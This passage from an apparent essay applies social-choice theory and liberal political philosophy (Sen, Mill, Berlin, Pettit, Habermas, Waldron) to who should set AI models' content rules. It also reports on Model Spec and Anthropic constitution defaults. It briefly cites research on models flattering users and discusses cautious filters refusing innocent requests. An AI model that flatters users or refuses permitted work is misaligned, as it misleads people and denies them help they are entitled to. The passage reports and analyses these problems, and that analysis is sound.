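Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura argued in 1992 that Sen's definition doesn't capture what a right is. Their paper, reprinted in Suzumura's collection, gives the example of two people who each own a white shirt and a blue shirt. One is a conformist who wants them both to wear the same color, and the other wants them to wear different colors. They rank the four combinations as follows, with the conformist's shirt first in each pair.

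| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conformist** | white, white | blue, blue | blue, white | white, blue |
| **Non-conformist** | blue, white | white, blue | white, white | blue, blue |

Neither knows what the other wants or will wear, so each picks the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad. The conformist wears blue and the non-conformist wears white. The conformist would have preferred that both wear white. These two outcomes differ only in the conformist's own shirt. If the conformist is decisive between them, society has violated the conformist's right under Sen's definition. Yet both people chose their shirts freely, and it would be odd to say that anyone's right to choose a shirt was violated.

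Gibbard had earlier used the same shirts to show that individual rights can conflict even without the Pareto condition. If each person is decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in the colour of their own shirt, all four outcomes violate somebody's right. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura avoid this by treating a right as the power to settle one feature of the outcome, here the colour of one's own shirt. The other features depend on what other people do, and nobody has a right to a particular combination.

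They represent such powers with a game form, which lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of each combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. In the version that Pattanaik and Xu describe, the game form also marks some actions as impermissible. A user's right over explicit fiction would then be the power to set a switch, and a company that ignored the setting would be acting impermissibly. An auditor could check whether the company respected this right by testing the switch, but to check a right in Sen's sense, the auditor would need to know how users ranked whole arrangements, including what the model did for other people.

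The people in the example already own the shirts they choose between. A right to wear either one doesn't oblige a shop to sell blue shirts, and a right to use a model's settings wouldn't by itself oblige a company to offer explicit fiction. Pattanaik and Xu use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between negative rights, which require others not to do certain things, and positive rights, which require others to do something. Prude's right to be spared explicit fiction is negative, while Lewd's right in the proof is positive and needs a stronger justification, because someone has to supply the stories.

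A list of permitted actions can also leave out the reasons for them. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of an employer who may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but not for being a Muslim. Freedom of religion would lose much of its value if it allowed dismissal for that reason. Similarly, an AI company may close an account because the user hasn't paid. If it closed the account because the user kept asking for sympathetic descriptions of an unpopular faith, the action would be the same, but the user's right to ask would be worth very little. Rights over a model would therefore need rules about why a company may penalise a user, and these are much harder to audit than a switch.

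Sen's conflict persists when rights are described as game forms. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura think it persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights. In the example of the two switches, Prude and Lewd each use a power that belongs to them and reach a result that both like less than another. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, worked out which game forms can lead to such results under different assumptions about how people play.

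### Formal work since Mishra

Few researchers seem to have followed Mishra in giving AI users formal rights, but economists still work on the general problem. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), which is not about AI, finds conditions under which a Pareto condition and a liberal one can both hold. In one result, society's utility has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, and society's attitude to uncertainty has to meet a further condition. Its liberal condition covers only choices that make no difference to anyone else's satisfaction, however events turn out.

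That restriction resolves Sen's conflict by removing the meddling, but it would be a bad model for AI norms. Prude minds what Lewd reads, so Lewd's reading would not count as Lewd's own affair. People with unpopular tastes would get the least protection, because others are most likely to mind what they do.

Research on AI alignment has moved away from Mishra's starting point, a single ranking for everybody. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against building one AI system to optimise humanity's combined preferences, because doing so would be less efficient than more pluralistic alternatives, go against the incentives of every developer capable of it, and risk concentrating immense power. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* separates the question of fitting a model to one person from that of representing a population's disagreements. A model fitted to Lewd would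 write the stories Lewd likes, but Lewd would have a right to them, in Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura's sense, only if the company and the other users were not free to turn them off.

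## Keeping some choices out of the vote

No method of counting votes can by itself ensure that a choice stays with the individual whatever the majority prefers. Somebody has to keep the matter off the ballot, and deciding which matters to keep off requires a test. The best-known test comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859).

### Mill's harm principle

Mill held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant", though other people may still warn, argue or plead. For AI norms, this would mean that the public may vote on a restriction only if it protects someone other than the user making the request.

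A restriction can pass the test and still be wrong. Someone who wins a competitive examination harms the losers, but Mill thought society should accept that harm. The test determines which restrictions may go on the ballot, and voters still have to judge whether preventing the harm is worth the loss of freedom.

Mill did not count being offended as harm. He thought a person's feeling for their own opinion and another person's offense at it were no more equal than an owner's wish to keep a purse and a thief's wish to take it. This standard excludes most of what Dworkin later called external preferences, unless the people who hold them can point to an injury.

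Mill objected, on behalf of the buyer rather than the seller, to rules meant to stop people getting hold of something, such as bans on alcohol. He made these rules an exception to his view that society may regulate trade because it is a social act, so his objection can apply even if a chatbot is a product. A publicly chosen norm against horror stories is a rule of this kind, at least where users cannot easily go elsewhere.

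### Six kinds of request

| Request | Who could come to harm | Does the test allow a rule for everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake of a real person | The person depicted | Yes |
| Instructions for something dangerous | Possible victims | Yes, but innocent uses count against a broad rule |
| Legal but offensive fiction | Nobody, if the user reads it alone | No |
| Help with a risky personal choice | The user | No, though the model may warn |
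| Mass political persuasion | The recipients, if it deceives them | Only against deception and similar harms |
| Use by minors | The minor | Yes, because Mill exempted children |

Sexual deepfakes are the easiest case. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), an EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Under the wording quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), nobody may market, deploy or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in a sexual act, unless the person has given free, informed and explicit consent to that particular material. A separate clause bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

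The main clause fits Mill's principle closely because of its consent condition. It allows such pictures of adults who agree to them, and it doesn't cover pictures of invented adults. The ban on use is harder to justify under the principle, because it seems to cover a man who makes an image of a colleague and shows it to nobody. One could answer that the image might leak, which exposes the colleague to a risk she never accepted, or that he wrongs her even if she never finds out. The first answer fits Mill's principle easily, but the second requires "harm" to include something the victim does not feel.

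The ban also burdens people who harm nobody. Providers must build in adequate safeguards, and *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among them. A cautious filter may refuse requests from a medical illustrator or a life-drawing student. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. That was one day after the ban took effect, which is too soon to judge it. If those sites stay up, the ban will mostly restrict general-purpose tools, which many people use for innocent purposes.

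Dangerous instructions raise the same problem of innocent users. Mill discussed poisons, which people buy for useful purposes as well as for murder. Rather than a ban, he preferred warning labels and a register of buyers and their stated purposes. These measures might suit questions about household chemicals, although a chatbot's register would be a log of private conversations, with the same dangers as any reporting norm. They would not suit biological weapons, because a register might identify the culprit only after thousands of deaths. Fortune reports that Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude ever to give meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack. The word "meaningful" leaves room for a student's questions about how viruses spread.

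Offensive fiction does not meet Mill's test for restriction, which is harm to others, so long as it concerns invented people and the user keeps it private. If the user sends a violent story to a former partner as a threat, the harm comes from sending it, and the law can deal with that.

Mill used the example of someone about to cross an unsafe bridge to discuss risky personal choices. If there is no time for a warning, a passer-by may seize the person, who presumably does not want to fall into the river. If the person knows the bridge is only risky and wants to cross anyway, the passer-by may only warn them. This limit does not apply to children or to people who are delirious or too agitated to reflect. A chatbot that declines to help someone in a suicidal crisis can therefore be consistent with Mill's principle. The principle would still rule out a publicly imposed rule that made the chatbot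 refuse to help a healthy adult plan a solo climb.

OpenAI's published position has been slightly more protective than Mill's. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) allowed the model to discuss any idea, provided that this did no serious harm "to the user or others". Mill would have rejected harm to the user as a reason for refusal if the user was a competent adult.

Political persuasion affects people who never used the model, but convincing someone is not the same as harming them. Mill thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish a speaker for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. After its 2025 survey, OpenAI kept its rule against tailored political messages. The evidence for singling out tailoring is mixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19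 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found that the model was more persuasive than humans in online debates only when it had personal information about its opponent. If the larger study is right, a rule against mass-producing false claims would prevent more harm than a rule against tailoring, and would leave honest campaigners freer.

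Mill explicitly excluded children from his principle. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update on how the model should handle relationships with teenagers. These rules can still reduce adults' freedom, because a company has to tell the two groups apart and may mistake an adult for a teenager. That adult then loses options until they prove their age, which may mean handing over an identity document.

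### Whether any choice is purely private

Critics of Mill have long objected that almost everything people do affects someone else. An adult who spends every evening with a romantic chatbot may neglect their family. Millions of people who each ask for news that flatters their political views may make a country harder to govern, although no single request does noticeable harm.

Mill anticipated the first example and replied that society may act when someone breaks a definite duty to particular people, but should otherwise bear the inconvenience for the sake of freedom. He wrote that nobody should be punished just for being drunk, but that a policeman who is drunk on duty should be. By this standard, the neglectful parent is answerable for the neglect, whether the cause was a chatbot, gambling or a hobby. The standard works well for AI because it doesn't restrict the many users who neglect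 nobody.

His reply to the second example is weaker. When harm builds up from many small choices, no individual has broken a duty, so waiting for someone to break one means never acting. A defender of Mill can demand evidence that the harm is real and that a milder measure, such as a warning or a different default, would not prevent it. That puts the burden of proof on those who want the restriction, but they might still meet it.

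### What users can change in two current rulebooks

OpenAI published the current version of its *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the same "red lines" and essentially the same ranking of instructions. OpenAI (2025) ranks root rules first, and these bind everyone outside the company. System rules come second, and OpenAI can vary them, for example by age. Next come instructions from developers (the businesses that build products on the model), then instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which a user can override without saying so. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

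Other defaults, such as objectivity, change only on explicit request. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user can ask for a one-sided answer, but the model should not slant its answers based on a guess about what would please the user.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 has fewer formal levels. Askell and colleagues list a few hard constraints that nobody can lift and leave most other matters to Claude's judgment. Businesses can adjust many defaults, and users can adjust some within the limits a business sets. Claude should examine a request to loosen its behaviour more closely than a request to be more careful.

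| | OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| What users cannot change | Root and system rules, and restrictions set by a business | Hard constraints, and restrictions set by a business |
| What users can change | Defaults such as objectivity, tone and format | Defaults such as clean language and gentle feedback, subject to Claude's judgment |
| On autonomy | The model may help users to reflect but should not decide for them | Claude should respect decisions within a person's own purview, and lean towards autonomy if a legal activity endangers only that person |

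Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know what people "really" want can coerce them and call it freedom. OpenAI addresses the same danger in its new text on autonomy. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it writes that a model which privately decides what someone really wants undermines their agency, "risking paternalism or worse". In OpenAI's example, the model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but must not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has made.

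Both companies let a business restrict users a good deal. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who are "overly restrictive" will lose customers. The threat of losing customers helps people who pick their own app, but not employees who must use the one their employer picked. Anthropic says that, whatever a business instructs, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere. The international lawyer Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, points out that Anthropic's own interests generally take precedence over those of users and businesses.

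These texts describe what the companies intend, but their models do not always comply. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole rulebook as it applies to text. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newest model tested, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 87%. Another model graded the responses, the prompts were mostly simple, and the scores do not weight rules by importance. The results still suggest that writing a freedom into a rulebook does not guarantee that models will respect it.

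### Rights clauses that no consultation can amend

The most direct way to protect a choice is to write it down as a right that no vote can remove. National constitutions offer a model. Germany's Basic Law, for example, forbids any amendment that would affect its principle of human dignity, however large the majority in favour.

A clause for an AI model might read: "The model will write lawful fiction for any adult who asks, whatever its tone, unless it depicts a real person without consent." The organisers of a consultation would check each proposal against the clause before anyone voted, which follows Nozick in putting rights before votes. They would return a proposal such as "The AI should never be scary" to its sponsor, who could resubmit it as a default for people who express no preference. After training, auditors would ask the model for a range of frightening stories and count the refusals.

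Most of the fixed rules that companies have now are prohibitions that protect other people from the user, or society from the model. A clause like the one above would protect the user from the public. Adding it to the existing rules would not be enough, because the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told the model to "default to inaction" when two root-level principles conflict. If the right to fiction and a ban on facilitating violence were both root rules, the model would refuse whenever they appeared to conflict. The drafters would also have to say which rule takes priority, or require the model to show that a prohibition applies before it refuses.

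A clause also has to bind the company. OpenAI can rewrite even its root rules at any time. In the October 2026 update, it moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, as Mowshowitz notes. The change may make little practical difference, but it shows that a company can demote a fixed rule in an ordinary revision. If the company can easily amend a clause that public consultation cannot, users are protected from the public but still depend on the company's goodwill. A contract with users or a statute would bind the company more tightly.

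The main argument against fixed clauses is that drafters make mistakes and circumstances change. In 2023 the organisers of Anthropic's vote rejected a proposal about reporting illegal activity because no chatbot could report anything. A right drafted that year might have guaranteed "any lawful output" without anyone considering assistants that send ten thousand messages at once. Short clauses about particular activities, such as private reading, are less likely to go wrong in this way than a broad right to autonomy, but they also protect less.

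### Collective bounds with personal settings

A more flexible design lets the public set outer limits and each user choose within them. OpenAI sketched such a plan in February 2023, and Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) developed a fuller version in *Personalisation within Bounds*. In their framework, law sets restrictions that nobody can lift, the organisation that provides the model adds its own restrictions or requirements, and users tailor the rest. The framework is meant to give people the benefits of a personalised model, such as usefulness and a sense of control, while limiting risks including over-reliance, invasion of privacy and political polarisation.

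The design needs a model that changes its behavior when a user asks it to. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls a model "steerable" if it can faithfully adopt a particular perspective or set of values on request. The paper distinguishes this from a model that presents the whole range of reasonable answers, and from one whose answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. Only steerability lets the individual decide. A model that gave frightening stories to 30% of the people who asked for a story, because 30% of the public like them, would represent the population accurately but give many readers the wrong kind of story.

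By 2026 OpenAI, the largest developer, described its own rules in roughly this way. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI still sets the limits, though it has asked people where they disagree with the balance.

One objection is that people seldom change a default, so whoever sets it decides for most of them. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked online participants whether they would be organ donors. Participants could switch from the default with a click, but 82% ended up as donors when donating was the default, compared with 42% when not donating was the default. A majority that won control of a chatbot's defaults could therefore influence what millions of people read without forbidding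 anything.

This power is real but much smaller than the power to forbid. The people most likely to change a default are those who care most, so a keen horror reader loses only the few seconds it takes to change the setting. The company can reduce the effect further by asking new users to choose, with no option selected in advance. When Johnson and Goldstein asked people to choose this way, 79% chose to donate. Asking about everything would be tiresome, so this suits a few important settings, such as explicit content and memory.

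Another objection is that a model which adapts to its user may learn to flatter. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. People who choose a model by taste alone may therefore choose one that makes them worse at judging their own conduct.

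The best reply separates settings that users choose from preferences that a model guesses. Adults who ask for unconditional praise know what they are getting. If an assistant flatters users because it has inferred, without telling them, that they enjoy agreement, they don't know this and haven't exercised any freedom. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes new rules along these lines. The model should not turn a single request into a lasting preference, and what it infers about users must never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. When users ask how it used what it knows about them, it should answer fully and correctly. If models follow these rules, users can at least find out that their assistant is flattering them and turn the flattery off.

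The most serious problem for liberty is that the bounds may leave people few choices within them. Suppose the public adopts 20 restrictions, and each denies 10% of adults something they want. If wanting one forbidden thing doesn't affect the chance of wanting another, the share of adults who lose nothing is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%, and the other 88% lose something. Group-aware consensus would not necessarily prevent this, because a restriction that 90% of each of two groups supports scores 0.81, well above the cut-off in Anthropic's experiment. Real tastes overlap, so fewer people would lose something, but those people would lose more.

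In this example, each popular restriction leaves fewer options in the settings menu, so personal choice disappears without anyone voting to abolish it. The organisers could require anyone who proposes a bound to name the people it protects and explain how they would be harmed. "No sexual images of real people without their consent" meets this requirement easily. "Least scary" meets it only if its sponsors can identify someone other than the reader who would be harmed. Sponsors would doubtless get better at describing distant harms, so somebody would have to judge their claims, and who may do that is a separate dispute.

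### Several rule sets to choose from

In the remaining design, different groups write their own rules for most matters, and each user chooses which group's rules to adopt. Several companies could offer different models, or one model could run under several sets of rules.

Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, proposes a detailed version of the second kind. Communities write "value profiles", which are machine-readable statements of what they want from an AI, including rights and duties as well as tastes. A user can belong to several communities and choose which profile is active in each situation. A parent who writes thrillers might use a horror writers' profile for work and a family profile in a group chat with the children. Members who disagree with a profile can "fork" it by copying it and changing the parts they dislike. When the profiles of people in a shared space conflict,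 the platform applies a procedure it published in advance.

Unlike a veto, forking lets a minority have different rules without blocking the majority's. If seven people adopt gentle rules for stories, the three who want frightening ones can leave with a copy of everything else they liked. They need no permission and take nothing away from those who stay.

Mayer's communities must still follow "meta-rules", which could bring back the problem of wide bounds. Mayer draws these rules from human rights, existing law and broadly accepted ethical norms, and wants broad democratic processes to establish their legitimacy. Some examples, such as preventing direct harm and protecting minors, raise few difficulties for Mill's principle. But another is a "commitment to ecological sustainability", and someone could argue in good faith that an assistant with this commitment should not order lamb. If the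 meta-rules forbade ordering lamb, no community could write a profile that allowed it, and choosing between profiles would not help a person who wanted lamb for dinner.

The usual worry about this design is that it would divide people. Mayer lists hardened "value-silos" as a primary risk. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma et al., 2024) gives some support for this worry. People who researched a topic with a conversational AI asked more one-sided questions than people who used ordinary web search, and an AI that shared their opinions made the bias worse. A profile written by people who already agree with the user might have the same effect every day.

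It is unclear whether many people would use such profiles. When CIP helped communities build chatbots based on their own rules, members hardly used them. Low uptake would limit the division, but it would also leave most people with the company's default profile. A universal rulebook might not unite people any better, since it would give everyone the same answer on a disputed question, and those who disagreed with that answer would have a reason to distrust the model. A narrower remedy is to let profiles govern taste and emphasis while the meta-rules require factual accuracy. Assistants for a religious community and an atheist one could then disagree about how to live but still give the same date for an election.

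Communities can also dominate their own members. A teenager in a strict religious family, or a worker whose employer insists on a company profile, may have no real power to choose a different one. Mayer acknowledges imbalances of power within and between communities, and says the design needs protections for minorities. The most important protection is leaving the final choice to the individual, which works only if other people cannot see or punish that choice. Mayer also mentions the mental effort of managing many profiles, which would be hardest for people with little time or little confidence with technology.

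### One request under each design

Suppose an adult asks for a very frightening story about invented people, to read alone. The table shows who would make each decision.

| Decision | Fixed rights clause | Bounds with settings | Choice of rule sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| May any adult have such a story? | The drafters of the clause, who have already said yes | The public, when it sets the bounds | Each community, within the meta-rules |
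| How scary is a story when the user states no preference? | The public | The public or the company | The community whose profile is active |
| Does this adult get the story tonight? | The adult | The adult, if the bounds allow it | The adult, by selecting a profile that allows it |
| How could the adult still be refused? | The company amends the clause, or the model misapplies it | A majority votes for a bound against frightening fiction | No available profile allows it, or the meta-rules forbid it |

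Only the fixed clause is enough by itself to protect the reader from a hostile majority. Bounds with settings protect the reader just as well if the bounds must pass Mill's test, but that requirement amounts to a fixed clause above them. A choice of rule sets is most useful for requests that no drafter thought of, because a community can add a permission without persuading the whole public.

Now suppose the adult wants the story's victim to be a real neighbour, identified by name and street, and plans to post the story online. The story could now harm someone else, so Mill's principle allows the public to make a rule against it. All three designs can accommodate such a rule. The clause does not cover stories that depict a real person without consent. The public can forbid them through the bounds it sets, or the meta-rules can stop every community from permitting them. The adult could still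 ask for a frightening story about an invented person.

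## Who draws the limit: replies from defenders of democracy

Someone has to write a rights clause, a set of bounds or a list of meta-rules, and whoever does so decides how much the public may decide. How far control reaches therefore seems to depend on who holds it. Defenders of democracy can use this argument, along with several older ones, to deny that Berlin's two questions can be separated. If they are right, nobody can tell whether an AI norm leaves people free without first asking whether they chose it.

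### One concept of liberty or two

One of the older arguments concerns the word "liberty". The legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, argued that every intelligible claim about freedom has the same three parts: an agent is free from some obstacle to do or become something. People often leave one part to be understood from context. Someone who says that Smith is free to leave the country may mean only that no law forbids it, even though Smith cannot afford the fare. On this account, "freedom from" and "freedom to" are two aspects of every freedom rather than rival kinds, and writers who seem to disagree about what liberty is disagree instead about who the agent is, what counts as an obstacle and which actions matter. The historian Quentin Skinner, in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, counts the belief that a single formula of this kind fits all claims about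 freedom among the most widely accepted in the field.

If MacCallum is right, there is only one kind of liberty, so Berlin can't contrast two. But the point that matters for AI norms can still be made in MacCallum's terms, as three claims about the same model show.

| Agent | Free from | To do what |
|---|---|---|
| One adult | Refusals that the company trained into the model | Get a frightening story |
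| One adult | Exclusion from making the rules | Help to decide the model's norms |
| The public as a whole | Control by the company | Set the norms for everybody |

All three claims use the same concept of freedom, and the first can be false while the other two are true. Berlin's argument depends only on that possibility, so it doesn't matter whether we call the reader's freedom and the participant's freedom two kinds of liberty or two examples of one.

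The formula also shows that moving from "me" to "us" replaces one agent with another. MacCallum does not rule out treating a group as the agent. People who see themselves as members of a family, a nation or a race may feel that a restriction on the group restricts them too, and whether they are right depends on the arguments they can give. A small religious community that writes rules for its own assistant could make a decent case. ChatGPT's users would have a much weaker one, since they may have only the product in common.

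Berlin thought colonised peoples might feel freer under local tyrants than under mild foreign administrators largely because they wanted status. MacCallum found this explanation too quick. He wanted to examine more closely whether rule by people of one's own race and religion counts as self-rule, and whether authorising a ruler makes the ruler's acts one's own. Applied to AI, the idea about authorisation would count too many restrictions as self-rule. Users agree to a company's terms of service when they open an account, so if consent turned restrictions into self-rule, even a refusal the company had designed alone would count.

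MacCallum also noticed that people tend to confuse two questions, whether something interferes with freedom and whether the interference is legitimate. Separating them helps the liberal side, because a fair public vote affects only whether the interference is legitimate.

MacCallum's example of a small town that introduces pedestrian crossings gives defenders of collective rules more support. Smith, a pedestrian, may no longer cross the street wherever he likes, but he now has right of way over cars at the crossings, so the same regulation both restricts and frees him. Some AI norms also do both, and counting only their restrictions would miss the freedoms they create. A rule that users must prove their age takes away the freedom to use a chatbot anonymously, but it may let the company offer adults explicit fiction that it had banned for everyone.

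### A generous company as a kindly master

Republicans, in the philosophical sense, think Berlin was wrong about liberty itself, not just about what to call it. They hold that freedom is non-domination, which means not being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, even if no one uses it. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies this idea to AI using the definition given by Philip Pettit, one of its leading defenders. By his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. A slave with a kind master may go years without interference, but he will probably arrange his life to keep the master kind. Berlin's liberal-minded despot has the same power over his subjects, so on this view they are unfree however little he interferes.

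Hamilton's own examples come from targeted advertising and social media. In one, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements don't follow him across devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has stopped him from doing anything, but he has changed his behaviour because of what the advertisers' algorithms might do.

The argument extends to a company that gives adults any lawful fiction they ask for but can withdraw that permission at any time, though how well it fits depends on each part of Pettit's definition. The company clearly has the capacity to interfere, since it can retrain the model or edit its hidden instructions. It may not be able to do so with impunity, because users may leave and journalists may complain. It has little power over most horror readers, who can easily go elsewhere, but more over a novelist with a year of drafts in its system.

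These are largely the same facts that determine whether a refusal coerces someone, but republicans can object before the company has refused anything. Someone who relies on an assistant for work might avoid asking it about an unpopular faith in case the company closes the account, and that person has lost something even if the model would have answered every question.

Liberals can answer that ordinary negative liberty already covers this loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer and others that a person's freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open and how likely other people are to block them. The worried user can ask about the faith or keep the account, but may not be able to do both. Probability matters more to the novelist. If there is a 5% chance each month that the company will forbid violent fiction, the novelist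 has a 95% chance of being able to write next month's chapter, but only about a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of finishing a book that takes a year. Pettit and Skinner reply that a person is free only if others cannot interfere with impunity, however unlikely they are to try.

In practice, both views recommend much the same protections. A contract that requires notice before the rules change makes it slower and more costly for a developer to withdraw users' freedoms, and an open-weight copy on the user's own machine removes that power altogether. The two views disagree about a company whose goodwill is certain but unenforceable, but users cannot identify such a company.

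Berlin's defenders still have to concede that anyone who cares about an adult's area of choice next year, and not only tonight, must ask who could shrink it. But handing control to the public would not necessarily make the adult free. If a majority can forbid frightening stories at will, horror readers are still subject to someone else's power, and each reader's vote is too small to do much to check it. Hamilton accepts that a democratic community's moral standards could violate some members' republican liberty, and reports Pettit's view that democracy is valuable because it protects people from domination. If that view is right, the public's power needs limits too, and a dissenting user needs some way to challenge a norm.

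Republican theorists such as Pettit accept interference that the person affected controls. His example is an alcoholic who may thank you for locking up the drinks cupboard. Similarly, an assistant that refuses to open betting sites because its user asked it to last week is not a tool of domination, provided the user can also ask it to stop. Individuals have no such control over a publicly chosen norm unless it is only a default that they can change.

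### Habermas on rights and self-rule

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas linked Berlin's questions for a different reason. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he argued that private rights and democratic self-government are "co-original", meaning that each presupposes the other. In his view, a law is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free and rational discussion. People can't take part in such a discussion unless they already have rights that protect their independence, because someone who fears arrest for speaking can't agree freely. But a general right to liberty doesn't specify what each person may do. Citizens have to work that out together, and no philosopher or king can settle it for them.

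If this is right, a majority that votes to abolish basic liberties destroys the conditions that gave its vote any authority. A liberal-minded despot permits his subjects to act freely, but they still lack any part in writing their own rights.

For AI, the argument is strongest where people use a model to form political opinions. A norm that stopped models from criticising a national leader or explaining how to join a protest would damage the discussion that later votes depend on. So would a rule that let officials read what people had asked about an opposition party. The argument gives the horror story much less protection, because a reader who cannot get one can still speak, vote and organise. Fiction does shape how people see the world, but a defence based on its political value will protect satire better than ghost stories.

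Habermas leaves a place for purely private choices. He says private autonomy extends as far as people do not have to give others acceptable reasons for their plans, and his system of rights starts with the greatest possible measure of equal individual liberties. This is close to what the horror reader wants, to be left alone without having to defend a taste. But because citizens decide what those liberties contain, Habermas shows only that there must be some private area, not that horror stories belong in it. A liberal will object that the public then draws the limit on its own power. A follower of Habermas can reply that Berlin, too, left most of the frontier to argument and haggling, and that it is hard to see who should do this if not the citizens.

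The argument gives little support to the consultations companies have run so far. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that Habermas distinguished solitary reasoning from justification addressed to the people affected, who can contest it, and that he wanted actual discussion with them. Anthropic's participants could not discuss anything with each other, and OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the people whose rankings had prompted them. A proposal by Levine and colleagues comes closer to a "soft" version of Habermas's programme, in which a model anticipates the objections affected people would make. According to the same paper, current simulations of this kind fall short on contested ethical questions. Even a good simulation would give real horror readers no chance to complain that it had misunderstood them.

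### Waldron, Dworkin and the final word

Even if everyone agrees that some choices about AI should stay with the individual, they will still disagree about which ones, and someone has to settle the disagreement. Legal philosophers have long argued about a similar problem in judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws that violate rights.

Jeremy Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, opposes giving judges this power in a reasonably democratic society. As Hutchinson explains in *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review* (2008), Waldron finds the arguments about results inconclusive but thinks the arguments about process overwhelmingly favour legislatures. He argues that citizens who disagree in good faith about rights are entitled to an equal say, which elections give them. Courts also settle disagreements by majority vote, but only among the judges.

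Waldron's argument depends on conditions that no consultation on AI has met. He assumes a society with working democratic institutions and courts, whose members mostly care about rights but disagree about what those rights are. He argues that a legislature's decisions deserve respect because every citizen has an equal share in electing it. Nobody elected the people who answered OpenAI's survey, so a company cannot use Waldron's argument to defend a norm on the ground that the public chose it.

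Waldron's account of majority tyranny also raises a problem for votes on private uses of AI. He distinguishes the people who win and lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake in it. Losing a vote about rights does not by itself make anyone a victim of tyranny, since both sides may argue in good faith about everybody's rights. The danger is greater when the winners decide against rights that only the losers need. Non-users who voted against chatbot romance at Meta's 2023 forum came close to this.

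Ronald Dworkin took the other side. Caputo explains that Dworkin's ideal judge normally respects what most of the community believes, but gives it less or no weight when serious constitutional rights are in question. Dworkin thought this was consistent with democracy, because democracy requires a community to treat all its members as equals. In his view, a majority that violates someone's basic rights loses its democratic claim to obedience.

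Caputo applies this to Anthropic's 2023 vote and concludes that the process could not balance democracy against the rights of minorities. Caputo calls the process majoritarian, which overlooks the group-aware score, but the resulting list did not give rights priority over other principles. Caputo proposes adding "meta-principles" that govern how the model weighs the rest, including protections for minorities. This would help, but the model would have to identify when a serious right was at stake, so the company that trained it would in effect be setting the limit in each conversation. Caputo also acknowledges that it is unclear how best to build such principles into a model.

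Someone on Waldron's side will point out that people disagree about which rights are serious, so Dworkin's exception leaves open who should apply it. Fallon (2008) argues in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* that courts and legislatures should share the job, even if courts are no better at identifying rights. He would let either one veto a law that might reasonably seem to violate rights, because letting a violation through is worse than blocking a harmless law, much as convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

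Suppose, for illustration, that a legislature and a court each miss 20% of laws that violate rights and wrongly reject 10% of harmless laws, independently of one another. If both must approve a law, only 4% of violations get through, but 19% of harmless laws fail. That trade-off is reasonable for rules about private reading, where a failed restriction does very little harm to other people. It is harder to accept for sexual deepfakes, because a court that wrongly strikes down a ban leaves the people depicted without protection. An extra veto is easiest to justify when only one side has a serious right at stake.

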